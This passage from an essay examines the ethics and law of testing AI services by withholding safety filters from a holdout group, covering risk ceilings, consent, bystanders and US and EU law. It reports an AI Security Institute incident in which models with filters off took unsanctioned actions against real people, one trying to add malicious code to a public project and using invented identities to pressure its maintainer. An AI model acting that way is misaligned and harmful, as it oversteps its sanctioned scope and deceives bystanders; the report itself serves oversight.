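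Suppose an ethics committee allows at most 10 expected extra events. The four-week test with 100,000 users would be allowed, because up to 8 are expected, but the one with 200,000 users would not. The ceiling limits only the expected number, so the actual number can be higher. With 12 events expected in total, there is about a 6% chance of 18 or more.

If the committee allows only 5 extra events, the two-week test is the largest in the table that qualifies, and it would miss the harm almost half the time. The sponsor shouldn't run that test, but could instead measure something more common that leads to the harm. In the earlier example of the 1% holdout, 300 people per 100,000 received a dangerous reply in a month without the filter, compared with 100 with it. A group of 10,000 would be enough to detect that difference about 99% of the time, with less than one extra serious event expected.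 This would show that the filter stops dangerous replies, but not that stopping them prevents injuries. Several companies with similar filters could also agree in advance to combine small tests, as researchers do for rare diseases, as long as the combined harm also stays under a ceiling.

The maximum acceptable risk to participants is disputed. Utilitarians hold that any risk is acceptable if the benefit to others is large enough and no safer method would work. Libertarians hold that competent adults may accept whatever risk they like. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, reject both views. They imagine a study that gives ten volunteers a 50% chance of dying and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If enough people had the illness, the expected benefit could outweigh the deaths, but the study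 would still be wrong.

Their explanation is that consent has limits. People make mistakes, and they would be worse off if their consent made it permissible for others to do something extremely dangerous to them. Respecting someone also means taking their safety seriously, not only their choices. Segal and Wendler admit that this argument doesn't produce a numerical limit, but like London, they compare research risks with those of other activities that help people. Donating a kidney, for example, carries a risk of death of about 30 to 60 in 100,000. Others have proposed a limit as high as a 1% risk of death, according to *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies*.

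In the four-week test, the average person's added risk is at most 8 in 100,000. Even if every serious event were a death, that would be well below the risk of donating a kidney. But donors, like firefighters, have agreed to the risk. For adults who cannot consent, international guidelines allow research that offers them no benefit only if the risk is at most slightly above minimal. Users who were never asked could have consented but haven't, so it is hard to see why they should be exposed to more risk than adults who cannot consent. A test that may triple the rate of serious injury would probably exceed that limit.

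### Benefits to future users

A sponsor may defend the harm to the holdout group by pointing to everyone who will use the service later. Wrongly removing the filter for all 10 million users could cause about 10,000 extra serious events a year. By comparison, harming 8 people in a test, or even 80, might seem reasonable if it leads to the right decision.

But keeping the filter already protects those future users, and it harms nobody in the test. If the sponsor creates a danger by proposing to remove a protection, it can't count avoiding that danger as a benefit of the research. Future users could gain only what removing the filter would bring them, such as faster replies, lower prices and fewer refusals. On London's distinction, these are mostly personal interests and can't justify serious injuries.

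The argument is stronger if keeping the filter could also cause serious harm. The filter might, for example, refuse to tell a nurse which dose is dangerous. Or the company might be able to afford only one of two safeguards and have good reason to think the untried one would save more people. Even then, on Segal and Wendler's view, the benefit to others can justify a risk only up to the ceiling.

### Harm that an average conceals

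When the average added risk is 8 in 100,000, some users may face much more than that and others none. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 users are in a mental health crisis, and that all 8 extra events would happen to them. Their risk is then 800 in 100,000, which is at least 13 times the risk of donating a kidney and close to the proposed limit of 1%. The total number of people harmed is the same, but the test looks much worse, because hardly any committee would knowingly approve exposing a small group to that much danger.

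In beta-blocker research, too, an overall result may hide a benefit to some patients. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* describes the CAPITAL trial, in which 801 heart attack patients either received a beta-blocker or did not. The rates of the main outcome after three years, 6.8% and 7.9%, did not differ significantly. But among the 280 patients whose hearts pumped somewhat weakly, the drug appeared to cut deaths from heart disease, heart attacks and admissions for heart failure by about two thirds. That finding is fragile, because it comes from a small subgroup and a secondary outcome, and its confidence interval only just excludes no effect. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that the benefit in a combined analysis of two other trials, BETAMI and DANBLOCK, also appeared to come mainly from higher-risk patients.

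An average effect can also be zero because opposite effects cancel out. If removing a filter leads four people to injure themselves but spares four others whom a blunt refusal would have pushed into crisis, the groups with and without the filter will have the same number of harmful events.

A sponsor should apply the ceiling on individual risk to the most vulnerable people it can identify in the test, not to the average user. With only 4 to 12 serious events expected, subgroup statistics will be of little use, but a clinician can read every case in full and judge whether the missing filter played a part. The sponsor may spot a problem from two cases with the same unusual history before the total reaches 9.

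## Whose consent is needed and when notice is enough

How much risk a test may impose on people depends partly on whether they have agreed to it. When a company switches off a safeguard, it can put four groups at risk, and one group can't agree on behalf of another. People who use the service directly lose the safeguard's protection. Business customers, such as a bank or a tutoring firm, build their own products on the model. The users of those products may not know which company supplies the model. Bystanders never use the model, but someone might, for example, use an unfiltered model to defraud them.

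### People who use the service directly

Nobody can consent on another adult's behalf. Both the protected group and the holdout group are participants by the standard medical researchers set for cluster trials, even though a company may object that the holdout group simply carries on with the old product. Cluster trials randomly assign whole hospitals, schools or towns instead of individuals. *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) contains 15 recommendations that a 19-member panel agreed on. It counts people as participants if they are meant to receive an intervention, if researchers directly change their environment, or if researchers collect data by dealing with them or by using their identifiable private information. If the people who receive the intervention are participants, so are the people in the control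 group, because going without it may affect their interests.

Weijer and colleagues also recommend that nobody in a control group lose effective care "to which they would have access, were there no trial." This weakens TikTok's defence that its holdout group merely kept the original version. If TikTok would otherwise have released the safeguard to everyone, the test deprived the holdout group of it, even if they had never had it before. But the recommendation covers only effective care, so it applies only if the safeguard worked.

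To give valid consent, people need to know the purpose of the test, what will change, the risks, the possible benefits and the alternatives. Weijer and colleagues allow researchers to ask for consent after random assignment, as long as they ask before anything changes for the participant. A company can usually ask first and then randomly assign the people who agree.

Suppose 20% of users agree when asked. A company that asks 5 million people gets 1 million volunteers, and it can put 100,000 of them in the holdout group and leave the other 900,000 protected. Volunteers probably differ from other users, but comparing the two groups of volunteers is still fair. At the invented rate used earlier, 1 serious event per 100,000 user-weeks, the 900,000 protected volunteers should have about 36 events in four weeks, enough to estimate the baseline to within about a third.

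The result strictly applies only to people like the volunteers. The company can partly check how far it extends by comparing volunteers who kept the safeguard with users who declined to take part, who also have it. If the two groups have similar rates of harm, the result is more likely to hold for everyone.

### Business customers and their users

A business customer can accept risks to itself, such as complaints and lost sales. Whether it can also accept risks for its users depends on what a gatekeeper may do. In research ethics, a gatekeeper is a person or body that speaks for a group, such as a school principal. According to Weijer and colleagues, a gatekeeper may give permission for a group to take part but may not consent for its members. The permission counts only if the gatekeeper's role includes the authority to give it and the members recognise that authority. It normally makes sense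 to consent for another person only when that person cannot decide and the proxy knows their values well, and neither is true of a tutoring firm and its customers. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, a background paper for the Ottawa Statement, calls for a more restrictive view of what gatekeepers may do.

To test on a business customer's users, a sponsor therefore needs both the business's permission and the users' own consent. If the sponsor can't contact those users, the business has to ask them. If it won't, the sponsor should leave the safeguard on for that business. The simplest precaution is to exclude every business account from the random draw until the business has agreed.

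A business also has its own reasons to consent to a test. Removing a filter might make its product faster and less likely to refuse requests, while its users would bear most of the risk.

When a trial teaches doctors a new practice, Weijer and colleagues don't count the patients as participants, because each doctor still has to act in the patient's interests. A business would be looking after its users in a similar way if its trained staff read every reply before a customer saw it, but not if the model wrote directly to the customer.

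Employers who give their staff a chat tool raise a similar problem. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* describes the FIRST trial, which randomly assigned 117 US surgical training programmes to standard or more flexible limits on working hours. The programme directors agreed to take part, but nobody asked the trainees. The trial met two of the three requirements for waiving their consent: asking wasn't feasible when everyone in a programme had to follow one schedule, and the trial was thought to pose minimal risk. An employer has a weaker case for not asking, since the model's operator can usually set a filter separately for each employee. Staff may also be afraid to refuse. Weijer and colleagues advise researchers to ask them without managers present, and not to tell managers which employees refused.

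These recommendations were written for health research and are becoming outdated. *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 articles that discussed them and found 24 gaps, including four on consent and three on gatekeepers. An update is planned. These gaps don't justify a sponsor relying on a business customer's signature alone, because the basic objection to proxy consent remains.

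### Bystanders

A sponsor usually can't ask bystanders for consent, because it doesn't know who they will be. Users' consent doesn't protect bystanders, since a user who wants help defrauding a neighbour will readily agree to have the filter removed.

Research rules mostly don't cover risks to people outside the study. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* notes that US federal research regulations mention only risks to research subjects, which has led some writers to question whether ethics committees should consider anyone else. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* gives the example of a participant who carries a location tracker while travelling with an undocumented immigrant. The tracker could put the companion at legal risk, but because the companion isn't a "human subject", an ethics committee may never consider their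 rights.

Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, who had served on a panel about trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers, criticise regulation and oversight for dealing poorly with risks to bystanders in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018). According to the University of Washington's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, they want research funders to arrange extra review of some studies, including when there is a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves. Companies pay for their own tests, so no outside funder would arrange this review, but an ethics committee could use the same trigger.

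Some philosophers think risks to bystanders are easier to justify than risks to participants. Researchers use participants to get data, whereas harm to a bystander is a side effect, and people accept many side effects of useful activities without being asked. On this view, a trial may sometimes expose bystanders to serious risk without their consent if enough people stand to gain. This is a reasonable argument for a vaccine trial during an epidemic, but a much weaker one when the main gain is a faster chat service. And if the sponsor plans to include injuries to bystanders in the test's results, it is using bystanders for data as well.

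Challenge trials offer a more practical solution. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* reports that some people want researchers to seek consent from neighbours or communities who might catch the infection. Researchers can avoid needing this consent by strictly isolating volunteers while they are contagious, which cuts the risk to outsiders to near zero. The burden of isolation falls on people who agreed to it. A chat service could similarly keep blocking replies that could hurt bystanders, such as instructions for fraud, even for users who have agreed to go without the rest of the filter.

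If the model can also act on the internet, the sponsor has to limit what it can reach. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered this in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, across seven models, of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a model tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

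AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and it worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to notify users the model had contacted. No member of the public was using the models, so this wasn't an unprotected holdout. AISI also didn't report a comparison with the filters on, so the incident doesn't show that the missing filters caused the behaviour. AISI also blames the open internet access and faulty instructions that made some tasks seem impossible. But the maintainer was a bystander. AISI could not have asked them in advance, and they learned of the test only after it had reached them.

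AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity after it began. AISI is now building monitoring that can block such actions as they happen, and it will require staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. A company whose model can send messages or run code should have both in place before removing a safeguard, because notifying bystanders afterwards doesn't protect them.

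### Forms of consent and notice

Companies can tell users about a test in several ways, which differ mainly in what users know beforehand and how easily they can stay out.

| Form | What users know before the safeguard is withheld | How they can stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | The purpose, the risks and the alternatives | By doing nothing |
| Opt-out | The same, if they read the message | By replying in time |
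| General notice | That a test is under way | Often only by leaving the service |
| Later debriefing | Nothing | They can't |
| Terms of service | At most, that the company runs tests | By not using the service |

Accepting terms of service is the weakest of these forms of consent. Facebook relied on it for its emotional contagion study, published in 2014. For a week, the company showed some people fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to see whether this changed what they wrote. According to Polonioli and colleagues, people who saw fewer positive posts used 0.1% fewer positive words, and those who saw fewer negative posts used 0.07% fewer negative words. Everyone had technically consented by accepting Facebook's terms, but nobody in the study knew about it, was told its purpose or risks, or could opt out. Most people don't read such terms, and even a careful reader can't weigh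 the risks of a test that the company hasn't designed yet.

An opt-out can work for low-risk tests if people see the message. *Routine Versus Clinically Indicated Replacement of Peripheral Intravenous Catheters in Adults* reports a trial in Seoul that resembles a test of removing a safeguard. Hospitals often replace the thin tubes in patients' veins every 96 hours as a precaution, and the trial tested whether staff could safely wait for a clinical reason. The ethics committee waived written consent because the policy applied to whole wards and both practices were within accepted care. Staff still told patients about the study, and patients could decline or ask for a new tube at any time. A company could likewise let anyone in a test turn the safeguard back on immediately.

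However, not opting out of a test isn't the same as agreeing to it. If a company emails 100,000 people about an opt-out and 30,000 open the message, the other 70,000 are in the test without knowing it. A reviewer should ask how many people saw the message as well as how many opted out.

General notice includes posters, leaflets and announcements. Weijer and colleagues recommend considering it as a way of showing respect when a committee has waived consent, but they don't accept it as a form of consent. For an online service, a message inside the product is much better than a post on a company blog. The company also has to state in the notice that some people will go without the safeguard, which TikTok did not do in its December 2021 announcement.

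Debriefing comes too late for anyone to refuse to take part, but it lets people understand what happened, seek help or complain. It is rarer than it should be. *Public Attitudes Towards Social Media Field Experiments* (Straub, Burton and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that fewer than 30% of papers mention any debriefing.

### When US rules allow a waiver

The Common Rule, the US regulation on research with people, lets an ethics committee waive consent or alter what participants are told under certain conditions. Whether or not the rule legally binds a company, these conditions are a useful test of a sponsor's reasons for not asking for consent. Northeastern University's *Waiver or alteration of informed consent* (2023) lists five conditions.

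1. **The research involves no more than minimal risk.** Withholding a filter against swear words would normally pass. A test that could triple the rate of serious injury would not. A sponsor may say that it doesn't know how dangerous the test is, but then it can't assure the committee that the risk is minimal. If the sponsor needs the test because the harm might be serious, it needs consent for the same reason.
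2. **The research could not practicably be done without the waiver.** Most holdouts fail here. A researcher who changes a town's water supply can't leave out one household, but a chat service can set a filter account by account and put a question on every user's screen. If few people agree, the test may take longer or represent users less well, but it is still possible. A better case for a waiver is Meta's practice of delaying enforcement on selected posts, because anyone might come across one.
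3. **If the research uses identifiable private information, it could not practicably be done without it.** A company has to link each account to its test group and to any later harm. It can use coded identifiers for most of this and look up names only to follow up a suspected injury.
4. **The waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.** Someone who isn't asked loses the chance to refuse. This matters most to people who rely on the safeguard, especially if the company has advertised it.
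5. **Where appropriate, participants receive more information afterwards.** Northeastern University explains that this is meant to ensure debriefing after deception. A company can meet it easily by sending a message, so a plan never to tell anyone is a bad sign.

A low-risk holdout could therefore meet every condition except practicability, because companies can contact their users far more easily than most medical researchers can contact patients. Weijer and colleagues require only minimal risk and infeasibility for a waiver, but the researcher must prove both.

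Common practice in medicine is looser than these rules suggest. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) studied reports of trials that introduce a treatment to one group after another. Among those that addressed patients' consent, almost half had waived it or not obtained it, and many gave no clear reason. A sponsor can't justify a waiver just by citing published trials that went without consent.

### Telling people without spoiling the result

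Companies often object that people behave differently when they know about a test. Users who learn that a filter is off may start probing for dangerous replies, take more care or leave. If the company tells only the holdout group, it can't separate these reactions from the effect of losing the filter.

The company can avoid this by telling everyone who takes part that some of them will lose the filter for four weeks, but not who. Since both groups know the same things, a reaction to the announcement should affect them about equally. Weijer and colleagues recommend considering this kind of altered consent before a full waiver when researchers fear that informing participants will bias the results.

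They also mention a design in which each group receives a different intervention and serves as the control for the other. For example, one group might lose a filter on tax advice while the other loses a filter on legal advice. Both groups would have equally good reason to be careful. But this design exposes more people, because both groups lose some protection, and a sponsor should rarely need it.

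Telling people about a test can change its results even if they don't know which group they are in. Suppose a filter normally cuts harm from 300 to 100 cases per 100,000 users. If participants check the model's advice because of the announcement, and this halves the harm in both groups, the rates will be 150 and 50. The comparison is still fair, but the filter appears to prevent 100 cases instead of 200. If a sponsor removed the filter because of that result, without telling other users to be careful, it would cause more harm than the test suggested.

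A sponsor should therefore decide in advance what it will tell users if it removes the safeguard permanently. If it plans to tell everyone, a test on informed volunteers will predict later behavior better than a test on people who don't know the safeguard is gone. If it plans to remove the safeguard without telling users, it has a reason to test on uninformed people, but it also has to explain why users should never find out.

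Participants may guess their group anyway. Anyone told that the filter has blocked a reply knows they still have the filter, and someone determined to misuse the model can keep sending requests until they find out. At the end of the test, the sponsor can ask people which group they thought they were in. If their guesses are much better than chance, the sponsor didn't hide the assignment well.

A company can keep users from knowing which group they are in without lying to them, if they have agreed not to know. This is very different from what New York says TikTok did, which was to give users a reset button that did nothing.

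### What people object to

Facebook's study changed what people wrote only very slightly, but it still caused a public backlash. Some people may have objected to not knowing about the study, and others to a company deliberately making users' feeds sadder. The backlash alone can't show which objection mattered more.

Straub and colleagues surveyed 499 US adults who regularly used Facebook, X or Reddit, and asked how important nine features of academic studies on social media were to their level of concern. More respondents (38.3%) rated participants' awareness of the study "extremely important" than any other feature. The figure was 21.2% for the type of data, 16.1% for the number of users studied and 11.2% for the length of data collection.

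Respondents also rated four published experiments on a scale from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable), and generally found them somewhat acceptable. Across the four, liberals' ratings were 0.37 points higher than conservatives'. These results offer a company little reassurance, because respondents came from an online panel and were judging academic research, and the experiments used methods such as private messages and public replies. The low ranking of group size also doesn't mean that size is unimportant.

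Defenders of online experiments sometimes say that the public is inconsistent, because few people complain when a company changes its product for everyone without asking, but they object to being used as guinea pigs if it tries the change on half of them first. This argument has some force when both versions are acceptable, because anyone who would accept either version for everybody has little reason to object to being assigned one at random.

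People who object to a test that removes a safeguard may simply be objecting to the removal, and they would object even more if the company removed it for everyone. A sponsor can check this by asking a sample of users whether it may switch the safeguard off for everybody, and whether it may do so for a random 1%. If most people reject both, they aren't confused about experiments. If they would accept removal for everybody but not the test, a better explanation of random assignment might change their minds. Either way, the answers are advice from a sample of users and don't count as anyone else's consent.

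In *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub proposes involving the public earlier, through citizen juries, community advisory boards or workshops in which users help design experiments. This would be especially useful for deciding how to word a consent request, since users can say which risks they want to know about. Weijer and colleagues also recommend consulting affected groups, though they don't treat the groups' advice as binding.

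An ethics committee can allow a study to go ahead without consent, but its approval doesn't mean that the people in the study have agreed to it. Facebook's internal review board approved the contagion study, according to Polonioli and colleagues. Straub and colleagues describe a LinkedIn experiment that varied which contacts the site suggested to users and may have affected their job prospects. It had passed an institutional review, but the users didn't know about it, and it too drew public criticism.

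The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, which became notorious in 2025, shows how strongly people can object to being tested on without their consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers used AI accounts to post about 1,700 comments in 404 threads on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people debate their opinions. Some accounts posed as rape survivors or therapists, and they adapted their arguments to what users had shared online. Nobody on the forum had agreed to the experiment, and the forum's moderators and Reddit condemned it when they found out.

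Members of the forum had invited strangers to argue with them, but they hadn't agreed to debate machines with invented histories. No ethics committee could have agreed to that for them, and on the Ottawa Statement's view of gatekeepers, neither could the moderators. Someone who signs up for a chat service has likewise agreed to use it as it appears to be, without hidden changes to its protections.

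### When notice is enough

Individual consent is the safest rule, but people who see a request every week soon agree without reading, which makes their consent worthless. A company that runs thousands of tests a year should ask for it only before tests that could hurt someone.

For a low-risk holdout, clear notice and an easy opt-out are probably enough, even though a strict reading of the Common Rule would still require consent whenever asking is practicable. The risk should be minimal even for the most vulnerable people in the test, and bystanders should face no meaningful extra risk. Informed experts should consider the model acceptable both with and without the safeguard, and the company should not have promised anyone that the safeguard would stay on. Turning off a filter that removes swear words might meet all these conditions. The company could show each user a message a week beforehand,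 with a switch that keeps the filter on and remains available throughout the test.

Testing a model without a filter that catches bad tax advice requires more than notice, because a wrong answer could cost someone their savings. The company should ask each user individually for consent, explain that the model's tax advice may be less reliable, and leave out everyone who doesn't reply. If the filter also protects the clients of professional tax preparers, the company should exclude accounts it knows belong to preparers, because they can't consent for their clients.

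Consent isn't enough for a company to test a model without a filter that experts agree prevents suicides. Segal and Wendler's limits on what consent can justify apply here, and someone in a crisis may be unable to weigh the risk. The company shouldn't even ask for consent, because the request could harm a suicidal person by revealing that the model can give instructions when the filter is off.

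## What the law requires of a company that withholds a safeguard

In the United States, a company can usually withhold a safeguard in a test without consulting an ethics committee or asking its users for consent. European law has stricter rules for some kinds of AI, but they don't cover most general chatbots. The laws that do apply to such a test are mostly about other things, such as false advertising, defective products and the protection of children.

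### Research law in the United States

The Common Rule binds few sponsors of product tests. It covers research that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate, and some universities and hospitals have agreed to follow it for all their research, whoever funds it. A company that pays for its own tests and has made no such commitment is not covered. The rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so a company can argue that a test of its own filter is product improvement rather than research, though publishing the results would weaken that argument.

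Working with a university doesn't necessarily bring a test under the rule. Cornell University, whose researchers worked on Facebook's emotional contagion study, decided that its ethics committee didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

Another federal statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on funding certain experiments involving human participants*, is more relevant but also doesn't apply to a company that spends its own money. It bars the use of certain federal funds for research that a court or the responsible federal official finds dangerous to participants' physical, mental or emotional well-being, unless each participant gives written, informed consent.

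Maryland closed this gap in 2002 with a law that requires anyone who does research on people to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it. The state's attorney general can go to court to stop violations. In 2014, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, both law professors at the University of Maryland at the time, argued that Facebook's contagion study and OkCupid's false compatibility scores had broken this law, because neither company had obtained the informed consent that the federal rules require, and accepting terms of service did not count as informed consent.

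The argument is persuasive for the contagion study, which Facebook published in a scientific journal. It is weaker for a private test of whether to keep a filter, because a company could say the test isn't research. A company based elsewhere might also object to Maryland regulating tests on users across the country. No court appears to have settled either point, so a company with users in Maryland faces a real but untested risk.

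### Unfair and deceptive practices

Consumer protection law applies to a company's test whether or not the company calls it research. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar law.

A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Suppose a company advertises that its chat service blocks instructions for self-harm, then switches the filter off for 1% of its 10 million users. The advertised claim is now false for 100,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wouldn't have to prove that anyone was hurt. A notice that some users will go without the filter would remove much of the problem, provided people see it.

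A practice can be unfair even if the company has promised nothing. The FTC has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Users who don't know that their filter is off can hardly avoid the injury. A company that measured only engagement would struggle to argue that the knowledge it gained benefits consumers. Injury may be the hardest part to prove, because the FTC has traditionally given little weight to purely emotional harm.

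Users cannot sue under the federal act, but many state laws let them. State attorneys general have also been more active than the FTC against social media companies. More than a dozen states have sued TikTok, and Carville and Mekelburg report that these states accuse its leaders of misleading the public about safety. New York's case most directly challenges the practice of leaving a test group without a safeguard, but it has not led to a ruling on whether TikTok's tests were lawful.

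Settlements can also turn voluntary safeguards into binding ones. In August 2026 Meta agreed with 47 states to change how Facebook and Instagram treat young users, such as by blocking notifications at night and during school. WVPE's *Supporters push for Michigan bills to restrict 'addictive' social media feeds* (2026) puts the payment at up to $17 billion, while Carville and Mekelburg give $18 billion, of which $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and Snap adopting similar changes and making comparable contributions. If a court approves the deal, Meta probably won't be able to withhold a promised change from some teenagers just to measure its effect, unless the terms allow such tests. A Michigan senator quoted by WVPE points out that the settlement covers only Meta's platforms and does not mention AI.

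### Negligence and product liability

A person hurt during a test can sue for negligence, but must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. The first two are easier to prove if the company turned off a safeguard than if it never built one, because it had already decided that the protection was worth providing. Users who relied on a filter the company had announced have an even stronger claim, since someone who undertakes to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly.

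Causation is usually the hardest part to prove, and a holdout can supply the evidence. In the invented example used earlier, the rate of serious events is 1 per 100,000 user-weeks with the filter and 3 without it. If nothing else is known about an injured member of the holdout group, the chance that the missing filter caused the injury is (3 − 1) / 3, or about 67%. Civil courts generally ask whether causation is more likely than not, and 67% meets that standard. If the rate without the filter were only 1.5, the chance would be 33%, and the injured person would need other evidence. Courts differ on how far statistics alone can prove what happened to one person, so the facts of the individual conversation would also matter.

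Product liability law focuses more on a product's design and warnings than on the company's conduct. In many states, a person who claims that a design was defective must show that the company could have used a safer, reasonable alternative. When a company withholds a safeguard from one group of users, it has already given that safer design to the protected group. Injured bystanders can often sue too, and terms of service they never accepted don't bind them.

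Courts have not agreed on whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, treating its app as a product for claims about its design. The parties later settled, so no appeal court reviewed that reasoning. Companies may also find it harder to argue that they could not foresee a danger. The Straits Times' *California enacts new curbs on social media for children* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards became "less reliable" in long conversations. A company that had said this publicly and then removed a second layer of protection would have trouble making that argument.

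### The Section 230 defence

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is a social media company's best defence, because the videos or posts that hurt a user usually come from other people. A judge relied on it to dismiss the lawsuit by Chase Nasca's parents.

Section 230 is a less certain defence when the claim is about the company's own choices. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let a claim proceed that a feature showing users' speed encouraged dangerous driving, because the claim didn't depend on what anyone had posted. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations to a child were the company's own expression, which Section 230 doesn't protect. Other courts have treated recommendations as publishing, which it does protect. A claim about an unprotected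 holdout has elements of both, since the company chose to withhold the safeguard but other people made the videos.

Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that others provide, so it probably doesn't cover most of a chatbot's replies, which the company's own model writes. Companies may still argue that a reply merely repeats a web page or a user's words, or that the First Amendment protects it as speech. But an AI company should not plan a test assuming it has the immunity social media companies have enjoyed.

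### Safeguards that the law already requires

If a law requires a safeguard for every user, a company cannot lawfully withhold it from some of them for a test. Expert disagreement, consent and a small holdout group don't change this unless the law makes an exception for them.

Two states require safeguards for companion chatbots, and neither state's law exempts tests on the public. These chatbots can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. New York's law, in force since November 2025, prohibits providing an AI companion without a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, including by referring the user to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, prohibits operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must also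 include a referral to crisis services.

New York's wording is harder to evade than California's because the AI companion itself must contain the protocol, and the version given to a holdout group would lack it. A California operator that applied its protocol to only 99% of users could argue that it still "maintains" one, but the argument would be weak because the protocol is meant to protect whoever is talking to the chatbot. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and in California people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

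These laws would affect the earlier case of the filter that replaces replies about self-harm with a helpline number. On a companion chatbot in either state, the company could not simply remove the filter for half the users, because those users would lose the referral. It could still test a less abrupt filter that keeps the helpline number. More generally, a company can compare two versions that both meet the legal minimum, or withhold a safeguard that goes beyond it.

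California added to these duties on 10 September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to Mondaq's *California Signs Landmark Online Child Safety Package*, operators must assess the risks before they make a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot available in the state. The assessment must cover physical, financial, psychological and emotional harm, privacy intrusions and discrimination, and operators must document how they will reduce these risks. A company could argue that switching off one filter is not a substantial modification, but that argument would look weak if the filter was central to child safety. The law also lets private individuals sue.

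Another law in the California package, AB 1709, bans features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and personalised feeds for users under 16. According to Mondaq, the penalties are up to $50,000 per minor for knowing violations and $25,000 for negligent ones. A company that kept 1,000 users it knew were under 16 on the old feed to measure the effect of the change could owe up to $50 million.

Courts may strike down some child safety laws. WVPE reports that NetChoice, an industry group, has sued to block laws in Georgia and Arkansas on free speech grounds, though federal judges lifted an injunction against the Georgia law in October 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) notes that no federal law requires the safeguards that Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat now offer teenagers, so some platforms might stop offering them.

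### Real-world testing under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains detailed consent rules for some tests of AI on the public. Article 60 allows companies to test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before releasing them, and Article 61 covers participants' consent. The systems are those listed in the Act's Annex III, including ones that screen job applicants, mark students' work or assess people's credit. A company that wants to use Article 60 has to meet conditions including these:

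- **Approval.** The company submits a testing plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may usually proceed, though some countries' laws require express permission.
- **Registration.** The company enters the test in an EU database under a unique number, with special arrangements for sensitive areas such as policing.
- **Time limit.** The test may last only as long as necessary and no more than six months. The company can extend it by up to another six months if it notifies the authority first and explains why.
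- **Informed consent.** Before taking part, people must learn the test's purpose, duration and possible inconveniences, their right to refuse, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded. The company must date and document their consent and give them a copy. A narrow exception covers law enforcement.
- **Withdrawal.** Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can ask the company to delete their personal data.
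- **Oversight and reversibility.** Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

The company must report any serious incident. It must also reduce the danger immediately, suspend the test until it has done so, or end the test. It remains liable under ordinary law for any damage.

The reversibility condition works well for a hiring system, because an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant. It would rule out many tests of a chatbot's safety filter, because nobody can undo the harm if a reply helps someone hurt themselves. This also makes it a good condition for sponsors outside Article 60 to adopt for serious harms.

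Article 60 does not cover most tests that withhold a safeguard from some users of a general chatbot. It applies to high-risk systems that have not yet reached the market, and a general chatbot is high-risk only if its provider intends it for one of the listed uses. A company can't use Article 60 to justify removing a safeguard from a high-risk system already on sale, because that system must keep meeting the Act's requirements once they apply. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't require them to ask users for consent before a product test.

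The EU's Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until those duties apply, companies can release most high-risk systems without meeting them, so they have less reason to use Article 60. The European Commission's 2025 proposal for the Omnibus would also have extended Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. A sponsor in those industries should check whether the adopted text includes this extension.

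### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess systemic risks every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include harm to minors, to public health and to people's physical and mental well-being. These companies must then take reasonable measures to reduce the risks they find, keep the assessments' supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request.

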